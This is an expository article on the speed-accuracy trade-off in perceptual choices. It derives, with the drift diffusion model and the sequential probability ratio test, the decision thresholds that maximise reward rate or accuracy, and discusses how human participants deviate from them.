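# Maximising reward rate or accuracy: how speed pressure separates the two decision policies

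## Evidence, thresholds and three goals

People and other animals make more mistakes when they decide quickly, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The best time to stop looking and commit to a choice depends on the chooser's goal. A person who wants as many choices as possible to be right should usually look for longer than one who wants to earn as much as possible per hour. For simple tasks, researchers can use decision theory to calculate both stopping points exactly, and they have compared these with how people and other animals behave.

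Much of this research uses one laboratory task, in which a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen, most moving at random and a few drifting together, and judges which way the few are going. In the version that Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) ran online for *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate …*, four of the 40 white dots on a black screen moved towards the top left or the top right. Participants could answer whenever they liked, pressing one key for left and another for right. They then saw the word "Correct" or "Incorrect" and, after a short pause, a new cloud. An early answer is risky because the random dots may briefly drift the wrong way, and the neurons that respond to motion add noise. These accidents tend to cancel out over a longer look, but time spent on one cloud delays the next, and nothing on the screen shows when further looking stops being worthwhile.

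### The sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard solved a version of this problem by independently developing the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. Codebreakers of the same period used a related procedure called Banburismus, after Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for its calculations. Gold and Shadlen (2002), in *Banburismus and the Brain*, later applied that framework to perceptual choices like the one about the dots.

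Suppose the chooser knows that the dots drift either left or right and receives a stream of independent observations. Each observation has one probability if the drift is leftward and another if it is rightward. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours one side. The chooser multiplies the ratios as they arrive or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. The chooser keeps observing until the running total passes one of two limits, then accepts the hypothesis on that side.

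In *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) designed experiments in which each observation is "up" or "down" and the participant has to work out which is more common. If 60% of observations point the right way, each "up" multiplies the odds in favour of up by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) and each "down" divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of one over the other matters. Someone who stops at a lead of eight has odds of about 26 to 1 (1.5 to the eighth power), will be wrong just under 4% of the time, and needs 37 observations on average. Someone who fixed the number of observations in advance would need about 75 to be as accurate. The saving comes from runs in which the evidence happens to be clear early, because the first person stops then and the second keeps observing.

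Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests with error probabilities at least as low, this test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the chooser knows exactly what the two hypotheses predict, so the result may not hold in a session where some trials are harder than others. A chooser who will tolerate errors on 5% of trials should stop at odds of 19 to 1, and one who will tolerate 1% should stop at 99 to 1, but the theorem does not determine which error rate to choose.

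### The drift diffusion model

Evidence from moving dots arrives as a continuous flow. If the observations come more and more often, each carrying less and less information, the test turns into the drift diffusion model, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show in detail. The model follows a single quantity x, the accumulated difference between the evidence for the correct option and the evidence for the other. It starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

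dx = A dt + c dW

Here A is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence grows towards the correct option, and c dW is a random push, equally likely to go either way, whose size depends on the noise c. The chooser commits to the correct answer when x reaches +z, or to the wrong one when x reaches −z. Because x is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, stopping at a fixed x means stopping at fixed odds, so the model is optimal in the same sense as the test. It also describes real behaviour well, reproducing the lopsided spread of human response times, with many fairly quick answers and a long tail of slow ones.

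Two combinations of these quantities are enough to predict performance. The signal-to-noise ratio ã = (A/c)² measures how easy the choice is, in units of 1/second. The normalised threshold z̃ = z/A is the time that the evidence would take to reach the threshold if there were no noise. In these terms, which Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, also use, the error rate and the mean decision time are

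ER = 1/(1 + e^(2ãz̃))

DT = z̃ · tanh(ãz̃)

The decision time covers only the gathering of evidence. The measured response time is a few tenths of a second longer because it also includes seeing the display and pressing the key.

At the threshold the logarithm of the odds is always 2ãz̃, so the odds of being right are e^(2ãz̃) to 1, and the error rate, ER, is 1/(1 + e^(2ãz̃)). The decision time follows from the average end point of x. Because x finishes at +z on a share 1 − ER of trials and at −z on the rest, that average is z(1 − 2ER). The random pushes average out to zero, so the average distance travelled comes from the drift alone, which moves x at speed A. Dividing the distance by the speed gives an average decision time of z̃(1 − 2ER), which equals z̃ tanh(ãz̃).

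Raising the threshold therefore makes decisions more accurate but slower. An error happens when noise carries the evidence to the wrong threshold, against the drift. When the thresholds are further out, the evidence takes longer to reach either one. The extra time reduces errors because the distance covered by drift grows in proportion to time, while the typical spread due to noise grows only with the square root of time. For a rather hard task with ã = 1 per second, the formulas give the following.

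| Normalised threshold z̃ (seconds) | Error rate | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 4.00 |

The first quarter of a second removes 23 percentage points of error. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 adds more than a second and removes about one and a half points. An easier task shows the same pattern over shorter times. One participant in Bogacz and colleagues' model fits had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 per second, and someone with that ratio would reach each error rate in the table in about a ninth of the time.

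The optimality theorem simplifies the choice between rows of the table, though it doesn't settle it. Bogacz and colleagues point out that if a goal depends only on errors and decision time, and extra time never helps once the error rate is fixed, then some setting of the sequential test achieves it at least as well as any other procedure. So, as long as difficulty stays the same from trial to trial, choosers with different goals can use the same mechanism and differ only in where they put the threshold.

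### Accuracy, reward per trial and reward rate

Three goals matter most here. Accuracy is the share of choices that are right, or 1 − ER. Expected reward per trial is the average reward from one choice, however long it took. Reward rate is the average reward per unit of time. If a correct choice earns one unit and an error earns nothing, reward rate equals accuracy divided by the average time from one trial to the next. A policy that is best for one goal can be poor for another, which is why Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, argue that researchers should speak only of "optimality *for* X".

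Maximising accuracy often also maximises expected reward per trial. If every correct choice earns the same amount and errors earn nothing, the expected reward is that amount multiplied by the accuracy, so raising one raises the other. This still holds when errors are penalised, provided that the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect choice is the same for both stimuli. The two goals differ when one kind of correct answer earns more.

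The simplest illustration removes time altogether. Let the dots appear for a single glimpse, after which the person has to answer, and let left and right be equally likely. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such one-shot judgements, treats the glimpse as a single number. Leftward clouds produce numbers that scatter around one average and rightward clouds produce numbers that scatter around a higher one. The distance between the averages, in units of the scatter, is called d′, and here it is 1. The chooser picks a cut-off and answers "right" whenever the number exceeds it. Measured from the midpoint between the two averages, the cut-offs that Maniscalco and colleagues derive are

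accuracy-maximising cut-off = ln(p(left)/p(right)) / d′

reward-maximising cut-off = accuracy-maximising cut-off + ln(Q) / d′

where Q is what a correct answer gains over a wrong one when the dots go left, divided by the same gain when they go right. With equal pay Q is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cut-offs coincide.

Suppose a correct "left" pays 3 units, a correct "right" pays 1, and an error pays nothing. Since the two directions are equally likely, the accuracy-maximising cut-off stays at the midpoint. With that cut-off, the person is right about 69% of the time for either direction and earns 0.69 × 2, or 1.38 units, per trial. The reward-maximising cut-off moves up to ln 3, about 1.10, so the person answers "right" only when the evidence favours it by more than three to one. They judge about 94.5% of the leftward clouds correctly but only 27.5% of the rightward ones. Accuracy drops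 to about 61%, but earnings rise to about 1.55 units per trial.

A person who answered "left" every time would be correct on half the trials and earn 1.5 units, which is more than the most accurate policy earns. A chooser who wants to maximise reward therefore has good reason to answer "left" to some glimpses that more probably came from a rightward cloud, even though this lowers accuracy. This conflict between reward and accuracy doesn't depend on speed, since both choosers see the same glimpse, and it would exist even if time had no value.

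### Free time and costly time

More viewing time reduces that conflict. If the display stays on for a set period T and the person answers at the end, the drift diffusion model gives d′ = 2√(ãT). At ã = 1 per second, the glimpse in the example corresponds to a quarter of a second of viewing. After four seconds, d′ is 4, and the reward-maximising cut-off has moved most of the way back towards the midpoint. Using it now lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With unlimited viewing, both policies approach 100% correct and the full 2 units per trial, because someone certain of the answer has no reason to favour the side with the larger reward.

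The same reasoning shows why neither per-trial goal determines when to stop. Suppose all correct choices earn the same reward and gathering evidence carries no penalty. The error rate falls with every increase in the threshold but never reaches zero, so raising the threshold always improves accuracy and increases reward per trial. A chooser with either goal should therefore keep gathering evidence without limit, even though the gains soon become tiny, as the table shows.

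Real people do not become perfectly accurate however long they look, as Bogacz and colleagues accept. A common extension of the model accounts for this by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial, for instance through lapses of attention. On some trials the drift points the wrong way, and more evidence only makes the chooser surer of the wrong answer. If the average drift is twice its standard deviation across trials, this happens on about 2.3% of trials, and no threshold can bring the error rate below that. This limits accuracy but gives the chooser no reason to stop, since a higher threshold can still bring accuracy closer to the limit. Ratcliff offered another explanation in 1988, that the evidence variable cannot grow beyond certain bounds.

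A finite threshold needs a cost of time. The most direct way to introduce one is to charge for it, so that the chooser loses a fixed amount for every second of looking and another fixed amount for every error. Wald and Wolfowitz used a cost of this form, known as Bayes risk, in their proof, and Edwards worked out the corresponding threshold for the diffusion model in 1965. Let q be the number of seconds of looking that would cost as much as one error. The best threshold satisfies

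sinh(2ãz̃) + 2ãz̃ = ãq

The left side increases steadily with z̃, so there is exactly one solution. In the task with ã = 1 per second, if an error is as bad as 10 seconds of looking, the chooser should accept an error rate of about 6.4% and take 1.2 seconds per decision. If time is given a tenth of that weight, so that an error is as bad as 100 seconds of looking, the best error rate falls to about 0.5% and the decision time rises to 2.6 seconds. As the weight on time approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, though slowly. If errors carry no penalty, the best policy is to guess immediately.

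In this scheme, either the experimenter or the chooser's own impatience has to set how much time matters relative to accuracy. Maximising reward rate needs no such outside setting, because each extra second spent on the present cloud delays all later rewards, and the size of that loss depends on how much the chooser can earn in the task. *Learning to maximize reward rate* compares time spent on a noisy stimulus to money, since a shopper who pays more for a better coat has less left for everything else. Malhotra and colleagues note that Wald's test applies to one isolated decision at a chosen level of accuracy, whereas a bird looking for food or a professor working through a pile of job applications faces one decision after another. For them, a sensible goal is to maximise the reward per unit of time over the whole sequence, and Gold and Shadlen proposed that people and animals in perceptual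 tasks set their thresholds with that goal.

### Fixed-time and fixed-trial blocks

Experimenters can create either kind of incentive by choosing how a block of trials ends. A fixed-time block ends after a set period, and a fixed-trial block ends after a set number of choices. Taylor and colleagues used both, with 60-second blocks for some participants and 40-trial blocks for others.

In a fixed-time block, the total reward is the reward rate multiplied by the length of the block. The participant cannot change the length, so the policy with the highest reward rate also earns the most in total. Answering quickly leaves time for more trials. In a fixed-trial block, the total is the expected reward per trial multiplied by the number of trials. Answering quickly only ends the block sooner, so a participant who wants the largest total should be extremely cautious.

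The formulas show that a threshold that does well in a timed block can do worse in a block with a fixed number of trials. This example again uses ã = 1 per second, with timings close to those of Taylor and colleagues: 1.3 seconds per trial for perception, the key press, feedback and the pause, plus another second after an error. In a 60-second block, someone with a normalised threshold of 1 second gets about 24 choices right. Someone with a threshold of 3 seconds hardly ever errs but gets only 14 right because there is no time for more. In a 40-trial block, the first person gets about 35 right in under a minute and a half, while the second gets nearly all 40 right but takes almost three minutes.

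This is why several research groups have used only fixed-time blocks to study whether people maximise reward rate. They assumed that such blocks suit the question better, and later experiments have tested that assumption directly. Fixed-time designs are also common in work with monkeys. However, the block type does not fully determine what a participant is trying to do. Taylor and colleagues told some participants in both kinds of block to collect as many points as possible per minute, which makes reward rate the stated goal even when the number of trials is fixed. A volunteer may also hurry through 40 trials to go home sooner, a motive that the points on the screen do not measure.

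## The threshold that maximises reward rate

In a fixed-time block, one threshold best balances the accuracy of answers against their number. In the drift diffusion model, this threshold depends on how clear the stimulus is and how long the pauses between decisions last.

### The reward-rate formula

Gold and Shadlen's formula for reward rate counts each delay in a trial separately. In the notation of Bogacz and colleagues, it is

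RR = (1 − ER) / (DT + T0 + D + ER·Dp)

The top line is accuracy, and the bottom line adds up the parts of an average trial:

- DT is the mean decision time.
- T0 is the time taken by perception and movement.
- D is the wait between a response and the next stimulus.
- Dp is the error timeout, multiplied by ER because it follows only the wrong choices.

Experimenters who work with animals often use timeouts because they encourage accurate answers without any need for unpleasant stimuli.

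A chooser with a threshold of zero guesses immediately, is right half the time, and collects one reward every 2(D + T0) + Dp seconds on average. A chooser with a very high threshold rarely makes errors but needs about D + T0 + z̃ seconds for each reward, and that time grows as the threshold rises. Reward rate therefore usually rises and then falls as the threshold increases, as *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) explains. The threshold that maximises reward rate is above zero whenever there is some delay between decisions.

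### Deriving the best threshold

The algebra is easier with 1/RR, the average time per reward. The threshold that minimises this time also maximises the reward rate.

At threshold z̃ the odds of being right are e^(2ãz̃) to 1, so the chooser makes e^(−2ãz̃) errors for every correct choice. Each reward therefore takes one correct trial plus, on average, that many wrong ones. The correct trial brings a delay of D + T0. Each wrong trial brings the total delay, Dtotal = D + T0 + Dp. The time spent gathering evidence, summed over all these trials, comes to z̃(1 − e^(−2ãz̃)). Adding the pieces gives

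1/RR = D + T0 + Dtotal·e^(−2ãz̃) + z̃(1 − e^(−2ãz̃))

Raising the threshold slightly shortens the delays that follow errors, because there are fewer errors, and lengthens the time spent on evidence. Differentiating each part with respect to z̃ shows how fast it changes. At the best threshold the saving equals the extra cost:

2ãDtotal·e^(−2ãz̃) = 1 − e^(−2ãz̃) + 2ãz̃·e^(−2ãz̃)

Multiplying both sides by e^(2ãz̃) and moving the last term to the left gives the condition that Bogacz and colleagues derived:

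e^(2ãz̃) − 1 = 2ã(Dtotal − z̃)

The equation for z̃ has no solution in elementary functions, but a computer can solve it easily. It has exactly one solution, because the left side starts at zero and rises with z̃, while the right side starts at 2ãDtotal and falls, so they cross once. Raising the threshold shortens the time per reward up to the crossing and lengthens it beyond that point. The reward rate therefore has a single peak, at the crossing, and a chooser who adjusts the threshold by trial and error cannot get stuck on a lower one.

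The condition also limits how high the best threshold can be. The left side is always larger than 2ãz̃, so Dtotal − z̃ must be larger than z̃, which means that z̃ is less than half the total delay. Adding 2 to both sides turns the left side into 1 + e^(2ãz̃), the reciprocal of the error rate. So the best error rate is

ER = 1 / (2 + 2ã(Dtotal − z̃))

Because z̃ lies between zero and half of Dtotal, this error rate lies between 1/(2 + 2ãDtotal) and 1/(2 + ãDtotal). For a task with ã = 1 per second and a total delay of 2 seconds, the range is 17% to 25%. A person who maximises reward rate in that task makes errors on about one trial in five.

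### Why the delay after an error sets the threshold

The condition depends on D and Dp only through their sum. Bogacz and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a task with a 2-second wait after every response and no timeout to one with a half-second wait after every response and a further 1.5 seconds after errors. A reward-rate maximiser should use the same threshold in both, with the same error rate and decision time.

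This holds even though the second task moves much faster. The reason is in the equation for 1/RR. Every reward requires one correct trial, and the delay on that trial is unavoidable whatever the threshold. The chooser can only reduce the number of errors, each of which brings a delay of Dtotal. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reaches the same conclusion from its own derivation, which treats the delays after correct and wrong choices as separate quantities. In that paper's experiment, rats had to wait about 6.4 seconds after a correct choice and 3.1 seconds after an error. Of these delays, only the 3.1 seconds, plus the time for perception and movement, affects their best threshold.

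But the two tasks yield very different reward rates. For simplicity, let the 2-second and half-second waits already include T0. With ã = 9.1 per second, an error rate of 2.9% maximises reward rate in both tasks, but a chooser with that error rate earns about 27 rewards a minute in the task with the uniform 2-second wait and about 80 in the one with the timeout.

This result does not depend on the drift diffusion model. Bogacz and colleagues differentiated 1/RR for any decision maker whose error rate and response time are smooth functions of a threshold, and D and Dp again appeared only as a sum. Experimenters can therefore test whether people maximise reward rate by comparing tasks with the same D + Dp, and they need to assume little about how people accumulate evidence.

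### What near-perfect accuracy costs

No finite threshold maximises accuracy, so the table below uses a threshold set for 99.9% accuracy as a stand-in. The clear dots have ã = 9.1 per second, the value for the participant in Bogacz and colleagues' model fits, and the faint dots have ã = 1. There is no error timeout.

| | Clear dots, Dtotal 2 s | Clear dots, Dtotal 0.5 s | Faint dots, Dtotal 2 s |
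|---|---|---|---|
| Best normalised threshold z̃ | 0.19 s | 0.11 s | 0.65 s |
| Best error rate | 2.9% | 11.1% | 21.3% |
| Decision time at the best threshold | 0.18 s | 0.09 s | 0.37 s |
| Decision time at 99.9% accuracy | 0.38 s | 0.38 s | 3.45 s |
| Rewards per minute, best threshold | 26.7 | 90.6 | 19.9 |
| Rewards per minute, 99.9% accuracy | 25.2 | 68.2 | 11.0 |
| Rewards per minute, guessing at once | 15.0 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
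| Loss from near-perfect accuracy | 6% | 25% | 45% |

With clear dots and a 2-second delay, the two policies yield similar earnings. The careful chooser spends an extra fifth of a second on each decision, which adds little to a trial that already lasts more than 2 seconds. With a half-second delay, the same extra time takes up a large part of the trial and reduces earnings by a quarter.

When the dots are faint, near-perfect accuracy takes so long that guessing earns more rewards per minute. Someone who guesses without looking earns 15 rewards a minute, while someone who is right 99.9% of the time earns 11. Someone who looks for about 0.4 seconds on average and is right 79% of the time earns more than either.

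The loss depends on the accuracy target. If the careful chooser aimed for 99% instead of 99.9%, the losses would fall to about 1%, 12% and 30%, so much of the loss in the table comes from removing the last few errors.

### When the two policies separate

The condition for the best threshold can also take the form

e^(2ãz̃) + 2ãz̃ = 1 + 2ãDtotal

In this form the best error rate depends only on the product ãDtotal, a pure number that measures how much evidence the stimulus could provide during the total delay. The product is 18.2 for clear dots with a 2-second delay, 4.55 for clear dots with a half-second delay, and 2 for faint dots with a 2-second delay. Dividing the delay by four changes the best error rate exactly as much as dividing the signal-to-noise ratio by four. When there is no timeout, the percentage of earnings lost through near-perfect accuracy depends on the same product. That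 loss is less than half a percent at ãDtotal = 100, which for the clear dots means a total delay of 11 seconds.

The policies separate when delays are short because a participant who makes an error loses one reward but gets another chance almost at once. Taylor and colleagues point out that in a slow task, much of the time passes whatever the participant does, so being more careful adds a smaller share to the total time.

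Hard stimuli also lower the threshold that maximises reward rate, because accuracy takes longer to achieve. Taylor and colleagues infer that, all else being equal, people who are worse at the task should answer with less evidence than those who are better at it, since looking longer helps them little. A participant who tries harder to be right when a display is difficult may therefore move away from the best reward rate.

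Penalties for errors bring the policies closer together. In *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, each trial had a 0.4-second blank screen and 0.4 seconds of feedback, and an error added 1.8 seconds. If perception and movement take 0.3 seconds, this penalty raises the total delay after an error from 1.1 to 2.9 seconds. For someone with ã = 1 per second, the error rate that maximises reward rate falls from 30% to 16%.

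Losing points for errors also makes caution more worthwhile. For the clear dots with a half-second delay, the best error rate drops from 11% to 4.7% if an error loses as much as a correct choice earns. *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010) shows that when an error loses more than a correct choice earns, the best error rate must stay below a limit that falls as the penalty grows. Under such a penalty, guessing loses points on average, so if the display contains no signal, the best policy is to stop responding. The same mathematics can describe a person who privately dislikes errors, although that dislike doesn't change the payoff the experimenter offers.

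Bogacz and colleagues show that when one direction is more common, both thresholds should be lower and the evidence should start closer to the threshold for that direction, at a point set by the logarithm of the prior odds. Suppose three quarters of the clouds go left and the total delay is 2 seconds. If ã is below about 0.9 per second, the best policy is to answer "left" immediately on every trial. The chooser is then right on 75% of trials, and looking first would raise accuracy but lower the reward rate.

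All these results assume that a quick answer brings the next stimulus sooner. If stimuli arrive on a fixed schedule, answering early saves no time, and a chooser who wants the highest reward rate should use all the available time to be accurate.

### Extreme delays and difficulties

As the total delay approaches zero, the best threshold also approaches zero. With no delay, a chooser could make arbitrarily many guesses per second, and half of them would be right. Real choosers can't reach this limit because seeing and pressing a key take time. If the clear dots came back immediately after each response, leaving only 0.3 seconds for perception and movement, the error rate at the best threshold would be 17%, compared with 50% for guessing.

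At the other extreme, the best threshold grows without limit as the delay gets longer, but only logarithmically. When ãDtotal is large,

z̃ ≈ ln(2ãDtotal) / (2ã)

Each doubling of the delay therefore adds the same small amount to the threshold and roughly halves the error rate. For the clear dots, increasing the delay from 2 to 4 seconds adds only 0.04 seconds to z̃ and cuts the error rate at the best threshold from 2.9% to 1.4%. A chooser who maximises reward rate would not aim for 99.9% accuracy until the delay reached about 55 seconds. Bogacz and colleagues doubt that the theory holds for delays measured in minutes, because the best threshold might then require decision neurons to fire faster than they can.

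The best threshold z is highest at intermediate difficulty and low at either extreme. If the drift rate is zero, the display contains no information, so the chooser should guess at once. If the drift rate is very high, a little evidence is enough. The following table shows this pattern for a total delay of 2 seconds, with the noise c fixed at 1.

| Drift rate A | Threshold z for the highest reward rate | Error rate there | Threshold z for 99.9% accuracy |
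|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 45.7% | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 21.3% | 3.45 |
| 1.45 | 0.69 | 11.9% | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 2.9% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25% | 0.35 |

The highest value in the third row follows from the condition for the best threshold. Differentiating this condition with respect to A shows that z peaks when 2ãz̃ = 2, or z = c²/A. At the peak, the odds of being right are e² to 1, so the error rate is 11.9% whatever the delay and the noise. A longer delay moves the peak to a lower drift rate.

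As the stimulus gets harder, the drift rate falls, and the chooser has to keep raising the threshold to hold accuracy at 99.9%. To maximise reward rate instead, the chooser should raise the threshold only until the optimal error rate reaches 11.9%, then lower it as the stimulus gets harder still. The gap between the two thresholds is small for the easiest stimuli and very large for the hardest.

As the noise c grows while the drift rate A stays the same, the best threshold z approaches A·Dtotal/2 rather than zero. The chooser still guesses almost immediately, because strong noise quickly pushes the evidence across any fixed threshold.

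### The optimal performance curve

To check a participant against the condition for the best threshold, a researcher needs that person's threshold and signal-to-noise ratio, neither of which is directly visible. Bogacz and colleagues removed both from the equation. The formulas for error rate and decision time can be turned around to give

z̃ = DT / (1 − 2ER)

2ãz̃ = ln((1 − ER)/ER)

Dividing the second by twice the first gives ã, so both hidden quantities are now functions of things the researcher can measure. In the condition, e^(2ãz̃) − 1 becomes (1 − 2ER)/ER. Substituting for ã and z̃ on the other side and rearranging gives

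DT/Dtotal = 1 / [ 1/(ER·ln((1 − ER)/ER)) + 1/(1 − 2ER) ]

The left side is decision time as a fraction of the total delay, and the right side contains only the error rate. Bogacz and colleagues call this relation the optimal performance curve. In the pure model, every chooser who maximises reward rate lies on it, regardless of skill, the difficulty of the stimulus or the length of the delays.

| ãDtotal | Best error rate | Decision time as a share of Dtotal |
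|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 10.5 | 5% | 12.7% |
| 5.1 | 10% | 17.2% |
| 2.65 | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| 1.09 | 30% | 15.5% |
| 0.45 | 40% | 9.0% |
| 0.21 | 45% | 4.7% |

Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, explain why the best decision time is longest at intermediate difficulties. Very easy stimuli need little time to reach high accuracy. The best decision time is also short for very noisy stimuli, because long viewing improves little on a random choice. Reward rate, by contrast, rises steadily as the task gets easier, for a given pattern of delays.

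The highest point comes at an error rate of 17.4%, where decision time is 19% of the total delay. Bogacz and colleagues round these figures to 18% and 20%. At any level of difficulty, someone who maximises reward rate should never have an average decision time above this share of the total delay, which is about 0.38 seconds if the delay is 2 seconds. A participant who takes longer has set the threshold too high, even if the dots are hard to see.

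Decision time alone can't show whether a participant has chosen the threshold that maximises reward rate, because the same time fits two points on the curve, each with a different error rate. An average decision time of 9% of the total delay is right for someone who errs on about 3% of trials and for someone who errs on 40%, but it is too short for someone who errs on 10%. The threshold is too high if a participant's point is above the curve and too low if it is below.

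Researchers can use the curve to compare people who differ in skill and tasks that differ in pace, and have since used it to test people and animals. To place a participant on the curve, a researcher must estimate T0 and subtract it from the response time. An error in that estimate matters most for easy stimuli, where the decision takes only a small part of the response time.

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* lists the conditions under which the curve applies. The signal-to-noise ratio must stay constant within each trial and throughout the block, the two stimuli must be equally likely, and participants must be free to wait as long as they like. Even when a well-designed experiment meets all three conditions, a participant whose drift rate varies can deviate from the curve for a reason unrelated to the threshold.

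### Variation from trial to trial

The curve applies to the pure drift diffusion model, in which the drift rate is the same on every trial and the evidence always starts at zero. Researchers often fit an extended version because it can explain why errors and correct answers sometimes take different amounts of time. In this version, the drift rate varies across trials and the starting point varies within a range around zero, for instance because evidence starts to accumulate before the dots appear.

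Bogacz and colleagues calculated the best thresholds for this version numerically, using values fitted to one participant. As the drift rate became more variable, the best threshold rose slightly at first and then fell. When the variation is very large, the average drift is almost no guide to a particular trial, so the chooser does best to guess. More variation in the starting point raised the best threshold, because the extended model requires the threshold to lie beyond the whole range of starting points.

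These calculations find the best constant threshold, but a threshold that changes during a trial might give a higher reward rate. Malhotra and colleagues list equally hard decisions among the conditions for a constant threshold to be optimal, and variable drift breaks that condition.

In the pure model, a single curve covers every case because ã and Dtotal affect the best error rate only through their product. The extended model adds parameters for the spread of drift rates and starting points, and each combination of their values gives its own curve. Variation in drift moves the curve down, so the best decisions are faster at a given error rate, while variation in the starting point moves it up. With a variable starting point, even a chooser who makes no errors needs some decision time, because the evidence must still reach a threshold outside the starting range. When the total delay is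 very short, the hump disappears and the best decision time falls as the error rate rises.

The total delay therefore affects the shape of the curve as well as its scale. In their later paper on human performance, Bogacz and colleagues state that the curve for the extended model depends on D and Dp separately. But they had earlier proved that, for any decision mechanism, only the sum of the two can affect the best threshold.

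The prediction changes again under the linear ballistic accumulator, which Goldfarb and colleagues also examined. In this model, each of the two options has its own total, which grows in a straight line without noise during the trial, at a speed that varies from trial to trial. The first total to reach the threshold determines the choice. The totals start at random heights, and in the standard version the threshold cannot lie below the highest possible start. Decisions therefore take some time even when the display contains no signal, so the best curves end at a decision time above zero when the error rate is 50%. When Goldfarb and colleagues let the threshold drop into the range of starting heights, decision time at a 50% error rate fell to zero, as in the pure drift diffusion model.

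The models' predictions therefore differ most for very hard stimuli, where guessing at once maximises reward rate under the pure model. If a participant in such a block takes longer than the pure model's curve predicts, their threshold may be too high to maximise reward rate, or the pure model may not describe how they decide. As the extra variation in the extended model shrinks, its curves approach the pure model's single curve, so the test is most reliable for participants whose drift rates and starting points vary little.

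## Why a reward-seeker might still wait longer

In timed blocks, many people gather more evidence than they need to maximise their reward rate. They may care about being right as well as about earning. But people who want only reward might also wait too long if they cannot set their decision threshold precisely, misjudge the pauses between trials, or are still learning the task.

### A compromise between reward and accuracy

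In 1998 Maddox and Bohil proposed that people pursue both reward and accuracy and settle on a compromise. They called this idea COBRA, for competition between reward and accuracy. Their evidence came from tasks in which participants could not choose how long to look. Participants sorted stimuli into two classes that overlapped on a visible dimension, such as line length, and one class was more common or paid more. When the pay is unequal, as in the earlier single-glimpse example, the cut-off between classes that earns the most differs from the one that gets the most answers right. Bogacz and colleagues report that participants chose cut-offs between these two values, even when the experimenters specifically asked them to maximise reward.

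In the earlier example, the most accurate cut-off gives 69% correct and 1.38 units per trial, and the most rewarding gives 61% correct and 1.55 units. A compromise halfway between them gives 67% correct and 1.52 units. It achieves four fifths of the possible gain in earnings with less than a third of the loss in accuracy.

Maddox and Bohil suggested three reasons why people favour accuracy. Earlier studies had found that people care more about being accurate than about winning modest sums. Experiments also tend to make accuracy more noticeable than pay, since participants often learn straight away whether an answer was wrong. Finally, participants must learn how the stimuli in each class vary before they can find the most rewarding cut-off, a difficulty that does not depend on a preference for accuracy.

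One of their findings also fits this last explanation. Participants came closer to the most rewarding cut-off when the classes were easy to tell apart (d′ of 2.2) than when they were hard (d′ of 1). Maddox and Bohil pointed out that earnings fall more steeply around the best cut-off in the easy case, so participants can find that cut-off more quickly. Participants also differed widely in how much weight they gave to accuracy.

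### Scores that charge for errors

To apply the idea to tasks in which people choose when to answer, a researcher needs a formula for what they maximise. One candidate is the Bayes risk from the first section:

BR = c1·DT + c2·ER

Here c1 and c2 are the costs of a second of looking and of an error, and q is again their ratio, c2/c1. Maddox and Bohil gave no formula of their own, so Bogacz and colleagues wrote two that add a charge for errors to reward rate. For tasks without an error timeout, these are

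RA = RR − q·ER/Dtotal

RRm = (1 − ER − q·ER) / (DT + Dtotal)

RA, the reward–accuracy score, subtracts a weighted error rate from the reward rate. RRm, the modified reward rate, counts each correct answer as a gain of one unit and each error as a loss of q units. The parameter q is a pure number in both scores, and setting it to zero leaves the ordinary reward rate. Unless the experimenter deducts points for errors, q represents the participant's own dislike of making them.

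Each score has its own version of the optimal performance curve. Let L = ln((1 − ER)/ER), the logarithm of the odds of being right. For Bayes risk, the curve is

DT/q = 1 / [ 1/(ER(1 − ER)L) + 2/(1 − 2ER) ]

The delays between trials do not appear in this formula. Someone who minimises Bayes risk with a fixed q should therefore decide in the same way whether the delay is half a second or two seconds, while a reward-rate maximiser should slow down when the delay is longer. The slowest decisions under Bayes risk take 0.136q seconds and have an error rate of 13.5%.

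For RA, let u be DT/Dtotal and let E be the reciprocal of the ordinary reward-rate curve at the same error rate. The best decision time then satisfies

E·u = 1 + q(1 + u)²

When q = 0, this reduces to the ordinary curve, u = 1/E. Raising q lifts the curve and sharpens its peak, but the peak stays at an error rate of 17.4% because error rate enters only through E. At q = 0.5, the longest decisions last 37% of the total delay, compared with 19% at q = 0.

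For RRm, the curve is

DT/Dtotal = (1 + q) / [ (1/ER − q/(1 − ER))/L + (1 − q)/(1 − 2ER) ]

Here a larger q also moves the peak to the right. At q = 0.5 the peak is about as high as for RA, but it occurs at an error rate of 21.5%. At q = 1 there is no peak, and decision time keeps rising as the display gets harder. A guess then earns nothing on average, so the chooser has no reason to hurry through a very hard display.

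RA and RRm each have a free weight, q, and some value of q will fit any single data point within a certain range. Suppose a participant errs on 10% of trials and has a decision time equal to 25% of the total delay, compared with 17% for a reward-rate maximiser at the same error rate. RA fits this point exactly with q = 0.29, and RRm with q = 0.31. A good fit in one condition therefore cannot show that a participant values accuracy.

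Further conditions can test the idea if the participant keeps the same q throughout. If the person in the example moves to a harder display and errs on 40% of trials, decision time should be 12% of the total delay under RA and 16% under RRm. Bogacz and colleagues also describe a pattern that neither score could fit with any single q, in which decision time falls steadily as the error rate rises from zero to 50%.

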